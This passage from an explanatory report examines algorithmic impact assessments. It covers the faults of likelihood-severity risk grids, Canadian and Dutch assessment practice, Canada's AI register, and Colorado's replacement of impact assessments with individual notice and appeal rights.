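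Canada's total is easier to administer, however. A government with hundreds of systems needs a quick way to decide which ones deserve outside review, and two departments that give the same answers will get the same level. Separate ratings are less predictable because no rule turns a 5-point gap in false positive rates into "high" or "very high". They are better suited to deciding whether to launch a particular system, since they show officials which problem remains. An agency could use a questionnaire to set the amount of scrutiny and separate ratings to decide whether to launch, provided it never used a low total to excuse a very high rating.

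According to the note, data protection assessments are also a poor substitute. They should already cover risks to other rights, but in practice they pay those rights little attention. This is a reason for caution about the EU AI Act provision that lets organisations cross-refer to a data protection assessment where it already meets one of Article 27's requirements. The city's data protection assessment might describe thoroughly who can open an applicant's file without covering missed rent.

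### Faults in likelihood and severity grids

The panel's ratings come from a grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Engineers and safety managers have used such grids for decades. The grids have well-known faults, the most serious of which is that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose one row of a grid covers losses from $1,000 to $10,000, and the boundary between medium and high likelihood is 10 percent. An applicant with a 9 percent chance of losing $9,000 has an expected loss of $810 and falls under medium likelihood. Another with an 11 percent chance of losing $1,100 has an expected loss of $121 and falls under high likelihood. The grid ranks the second risk higher, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large.

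*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that such reversals are a general problem. Grids can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, following a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Benefit investigations may well fit this pattern, with many anxious phone calls and a few evictions.

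The likelihood rating also depends on whom the assessor counts. Suppose the city defines "low" as below 1 percent, "medium" as 1 to 10 percent and "high" as 10 to 50 percent. The risk that a needless investigation causes missed rent can then fall into any of the three:

| People counted | Share who miss rent | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.84% | Low |
| Applicants in group B | 2.4% | Medium |
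| Wrongly flagged applicants in group B | 30% | High |

All three figures are correct. The panel above rated this likelihood as medium because it looked at group B, but an assessor who pooled the groups would have rated it low. A sound assessment therefore includes the group and the denominator beside each rating, and a separate rating for the worst-affected group.

Describing likelihood only in words causes a different problem. Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to interpret phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The interpretations varied widely and often differed from the IPCC's definitions. Two members of the city's panel could agree that a harm is "likely" while one means 30 percent and the other means 80 percent.

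The city can avoid some of these faults by recording its estimates as ranges before it chooses a rating. For missed rent in group B, it might record "30 to 70 households a year, based on last year's investigations". A reader can then see whether a different boundary would change the rating. Grids remain useful for harms that nobody can count, such as humiliation, because a false number would be worse than a rough category. For these harms, the panel's written reasons are more informative than the rating.

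### Safeguards and the decision to proceed

The most effective safeguard may be outside the model, although assessors tend to look for one within it. Equalising the two groups' false positive rates would reduce the number of households that miss the rent from 84 to about 74. If the city instead kept paying benefits during investigations, it could prevent nearly all 84 cases without changing the model. However, it would make some extra overpayments on the 720 flagged applications that do contain errors, and it might struggle to recover that money.

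After choosing safeguards, the panel rates the risk to each right again. Continued payment might reduce the risk to social assistance from high to low. The risk to non-discrimination would stay very high, because the system would still flag honest applicants in group B twice as often. To lower it, the city would need a different model or a different way of choosing applications.

These forms often list human review as a safeguard, but assessors should lower a rating because of it only if they have evidence that reviewers correct mistakes. Doctors who could overrule the hospital software undid little of its bias. The city could test this by giving caseworkers a sample of past flags, including some known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

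Neither the Canadian nor the EU procedure sets a score at which an organisation must abandon its plans, though other laws may forbid the use. At Canada's level IV, a department needs higher approval but may still proceed. An organisation can write its own stopping rule before it sees the results. The city might decide that it will not launch if any right still has a very high rating after safeguards, or if another option would find nearly as many errors with clearly less harm. Under that rule, the present system would not launch. An official could still overrule the panel, but would have to give reasons in public.

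### Publication and review

Canadian departments must publish their final assessments on the government's open data portal, in English and French, before the system goes into production. In the EU, the regulator receives the completed form. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Banks and insurers have no such duty, so people they score may never see the assessment.

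A useful publication includes the test results, the denominators, the harms people raised in workshops and the reasons for rejecting other options. The city may need to withhold details that would help people evade checks, such as the exact weight of each input, but it has less reason to withhold error rates by group.

The city also has to decide what will reopen the assessment. Canadian departments must review theirs on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in changing conditions, or reach level III or IV. A new model version, a new threshold or a change in benefit rules should clearly trigger a review, but a system's effects can also change when nobody has altered it.

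The city needs numerical triggers for a review. It expects the system to flag 20 percent of group B's applications. In a quarter with 500 applications from group B, the rate would normally vary by chance between about 16.5 and 23.5 percent, so a rate outside that range should start a review. A fall in the number of applications from group B should also start one, because error rates do not include people who are afraid to apply.

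## Whether impact assessments find and prevent harm

An organisation can complete an impact assessment without protecting anybody. To show that assessments work, researchers would need evidence of at least one of these results:

| Result | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The assessors predicted a harm that later occurred | A dated forecast, and a count of the harm after launch |
| The organisation changed the system or the procedure around it | Versions from before and after, and a record linking the change to the assessment |
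| The organisation dropped the system | A record that the decision rested on the assessment rather than on cost or politics |

A successful safeguard can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose the invented city forecasts that needless investigations will cause 30 to 70 households in group B to miss rent each year. It decides to keep paying benefits during investigations, and then counts only three missed rent payments. The forecast may still have been right about what would have happened without the safeguard. To find out, the city could record two forecasts, one with the safeguard and one without. If it cannot afford to introduce the safeguard everywhere at once, it could start in half of its districts and compare them with the rest.

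### A forecast and the applicants' accounts

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary resident visa applications into tiers by complexity. These visas cover visits such as holidays and family stays. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published impact assessment with what applicants wrote online.

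The department's answers to the federal questionnaire put the system at level II, "moderate impact". The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the software only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model, a decision tree, and praised it as transparent. The department kept the decision tree partly because more complex models would be harder to explain. But the assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or how it defines the tiers, and many of the supporting records are not public. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation.

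The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. About 5 percent were on topics specific to temporary visas. One user described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours, and asked whether the C$1,500 he had declared was too little. Another reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

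| Subject | The official documents | The applicants' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding decisions | The model is easy to interpret | People guess how much money or which documents will be enough |
| Equal treatment | The department tests for bias, with explicit reference to gender | People ask whether nationality or an earlier American visa matters |
| Waiting | The effects are moderate and reversible | Delays disrupt jobs, family visits and care around a birth |

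These accounts describe harms that the assessment barely covers, but they do not show that the software caused those harms. Officers issued the refusals, and waiting times also depend on staffing and the number of applications. People who got a visa quickly have less reason to post. The software may even have shortened the wait for complex cases by freeing officers' time, although Das and colleagues argue that most of the gain goes to applicants who already looked low-risk. The department could test the software's effect on waiting times by comparing them before and after it was introduced, separately for each tier and nationality. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether "moderate" was the right forecast.

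### How a form directs attention

Assessors can predict only the harms they think of, and the questions on a form influence what they think of. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied this in an 80-minute university class with 38 students. In teams of three or four, the students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot, intended for either general use or job interviews. Each team used one of three forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information officers.

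Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and 15 of the 19 who changed their rating became more concerned. The researchers ran no significance tests. A sign test on those 19 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this overstates the evidence because teammates influenced each other. No comparison group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone might have had the same effect.

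The differences between the forms are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the American form began to worry about children. Each form had explicitly raised the subject. A student who used the Canadian form complained that it didn't ask about accessibility or which groups might suffer most, though Canada has since added questions on accessibility. The influence of a form's questions may also help to explain why the visa assessment paid so little attention to waiting.

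Some students could not follow how the Canadian form calculated its score. One wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". That feature would help teams improve their designs, but a less scrupulous team could use it to pick answers that lower the score. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms did not fit, because nobody had specified what people would use the chatbot for.

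Other researchers have mainly asked whether people like a form. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) showed a completed report and a baseline version to eight practitioners at one technology company and five compliance experts. It asked them, among other questions, whether the report contained the information regulations require and whether it would suit other uses and roles. Their answers can help someone design a clearer report, but they cannot show whether the report prevents harm.

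### Fifteen Dutch pilots

In 2021 Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots that began in 2023 with real organisations, which could act on what they found. Participants included the tax authority, several municipalities and the military police. The standard format was five hours of moderated discussion, usually spread over two or three days, with between three and twenty people at each session.

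Participants who had doubted the exercise viewed it more favourably afterwards, and many valued hearing from colleagues with legal, ethical and technical backgrounds. One said it had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". In some pilots, the team found ethical problems serious enough to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake.

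The published findings do not cover what the organisations changed afterwards, or whether any of them abandoned a system. The university's supervisors did not normally have access to the completed documents. Almost all the systems were already built or in use, so the pilots provide little evidence about predicting harm. Some organisations had not decided beforehand what the exercise was for, including whether it would inform a decision to launch. The pilots often left time to discuss data quality and performance only in general terms.

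The sample also favoured the tool. All the organisations volunteered, and the organisers widened their search beyond municipalities because too few applied. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made very risky or controversial systems less likely to appear. Utrecht had also designed the tool it was helping to evaluate. A later journal article, announced by the university's Data School (2025), draws on the same 15 cases, so it is not independent confirmation.

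Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations could treat the assessment as a "checkbox", giving the expected answers without much thought. They also say that a finding of disproportionate harm is a reason to revise or stop a system, but a favourable finding is not enough to justify going ahead. Five hours of discussion can miss a problem. Amsterdam, for example, cancelled its welfare model only after a live pilot.

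### The value of a written record

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst (2021) gives a reason to require assessments even if many fail to improve the systems. Selbst separates two goals. The first is to make developers consider social effects early, while changes are still easy to make. The second is to leave a record of their choices and tests that regulators and the public can use later.

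Selbst expects many companies to undermine the first goal. Only developers have the information needed for a good assessment, so the law has to leave them some discretion, which they will tend to use to avoid liability and protect profits. A company might decide not to measure a disparity because a written result could become evidence in court. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, documented a related pattern in American employment law. Companies responded to vague duties with policies, training and diversity offices, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance even where discrimination continued. Selbst concludes that assessments will improve design only in organisations that want to do more than comply.

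The second goal can be met even if companies comply only partly. Even a self-interested assessment may record which data a company used, what it tested and which options it rejected. Without that information, lawmakers know less about what they are regulating. Selbst calls assessments a "second-best approach" and accepts that stricter rules may be justified immediately for some uses, such as facial recognition. He also concedes that if legislators get only one chance to act, a weak law could waste it. New York's hiring audits offer some support for his argument, because outsiders could find faults in the audits only after employers had published them.

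Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, is patchy. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. The register lists 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees. Roughly a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify whether the system does.

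The entries often mention speed and reduced workloads but rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, how uncertain its results are, or how free they are to disagree with it. For example, the border agency has a search tool that draws on 28 banks of personal data to help flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review those flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a check.

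Few entries refer to a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a separate count of 303 automated government tools, of which only 4 percent, about 12, had a public assessment. These figures do not measure how many departments broke the rules, because many government tools, such as translation software, make no decisions about people and may not need an assessment. Some assessments may also be unpublished.

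Definitions of AI also create gaps in the register. It has no entry named Chinook, a tool that Canadian immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarise visa files. The department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool rather than AI. Lawyers have raised concerns that officers who rely on its summaries may not read the full application, a risk that would exist whether or not the tool counts as AI. The study examined descriptions of systems, so it cannot show how well the systems work.

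### Who can act on an assessment

A record helps the people affected only if somebody can use it to demand changes. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, written by the team behind Metcalf and colleagues' paper on impacts and harms, compares assessments in fields such as the environment, privacy and human rights. It sets three conditions for real accountability:

- The impacts that assessors record stay as close as possible to the harms people suffer.
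- A broad range of people help to decide how the assessment process works.
- The process deals with the known ways in which each of its parts can fail, including the choice of assessors, public access, consultation and redress.

The visa assessment falls short of the first condition because its rating barely reflects how a long wait affects a family. It may not meet the second either. The department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office, but many applicants live abroad and have little influence over a Canadian agency.

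Data & Society also points out that a system can cause harm while working as designed. Facial recognition can discourage people from joining a protest even if it never misidentifies anyone. Lower error rates would not remove that harm, so assessors need people who can challenge a system's purpose. The three conditions come from comparing institutions, and nobody has yet shown that meeting them reduces harm. Data & Society describes the effectiveness of algorithmic impact assessments as uncertain.

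### Notice, explanation and appeal

Another approach is to give rights to each person who receives a decision. The organisation tells them that it used an automated system, explains the result, and lets them correct their data and ask a human to reconsider. This requires no forecast, so it can deal with harms that no assessor imagined. The person may also know something the organisation does not. People who received Robodebt notices knew when they had stopped working, which the tax records often did not show.

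But these rights usually help one person at a time, after the harm has started. In the invented city, an appeal that takes a month may come too late to prevent a missed rent payment. A right to correct data would have done little for the Black patients the hospital software passed over, because their spending records may have been accurate. People who are too afraid to apply receive no decision to appeal.

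The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal would have governments require impact assessments and let people challenge harmful uses that an agency had failed to correct, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. If an agency counts appeals and their outcomes by group, it also gets some of the evidence it needs to check its forecasts, though only about people who appeal.

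### Colorado's change of course

Colorado has chosen individual rights over impact assessments. In 2024 it passed a law requiring organisations to assess the impact of AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and health care. Legislators delayed its start to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026.

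From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. That person can ask to see and correct the data and request a meaningful human review. Developers must give their customers documentation on intended uses, types of training data and known limitations.

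In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Colorado's new law removes the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and no longer requires risk management programmes, impact assessments or reports to the attorney general. EPIC adds that many of the organisations likely to use algorithmic decision systems are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

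The main arguments for the change are cost and legal risk. When Polis signed the 2024 law, he warned that its complex compliance rules could hold back the technology industry, and said he would prefer a national approach. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. As EPIC notes, the replacement removes many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of the claims may become moot. Supporters can also argue that a right to human review gives people a more concrete benefit than an impact assessment they may never see.

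Neither side can point to results from Colorado, because the 2024 law never took effect. The new law leaves a gap before launch, because developers have to disclose known limitations, but one that has never compared error rates between groups may have few to disclose. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that complying with the new act is no defence against a discrimination claim. That gives organisations a reason to test, but somebody usually has to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim.

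The right to an explanation may also not cover some harms. Morrison Foerster's summary of the law defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, revokes or materially reduces access to something, or offers it on much worse terms. Under that definition, the 520 applicants the invented city needlessly investigates might not qualify for an explanation, because most would eventually receive their benefits. They would then have no right to learn that software had selected them.

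### California and the federal government

California's regulations, finalised in 2025, combine individual rights with risk assessments. Businesses must notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, and people can opt out without first receiving an unfavourable decision. Morrison Foerster contrasts this with Colorado's rights, which apply after such a decision. Businesses must also assess the risks before they start using the technology in this way. As adopted, the regulations gave them until the end of 2027 to assess uses that had already begun, with the first summaries due at the state's privacy agency in April 2028.

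In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or access to public services. The memorandum required agencies to test such systems before using them, complete an impact assessment, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Agencies had a year to bring existing systems into compliance, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. A later administration could withdraw these requirements without a vote in Congress because, unlike those in Colorado's 2024 law, they are not set by statute.
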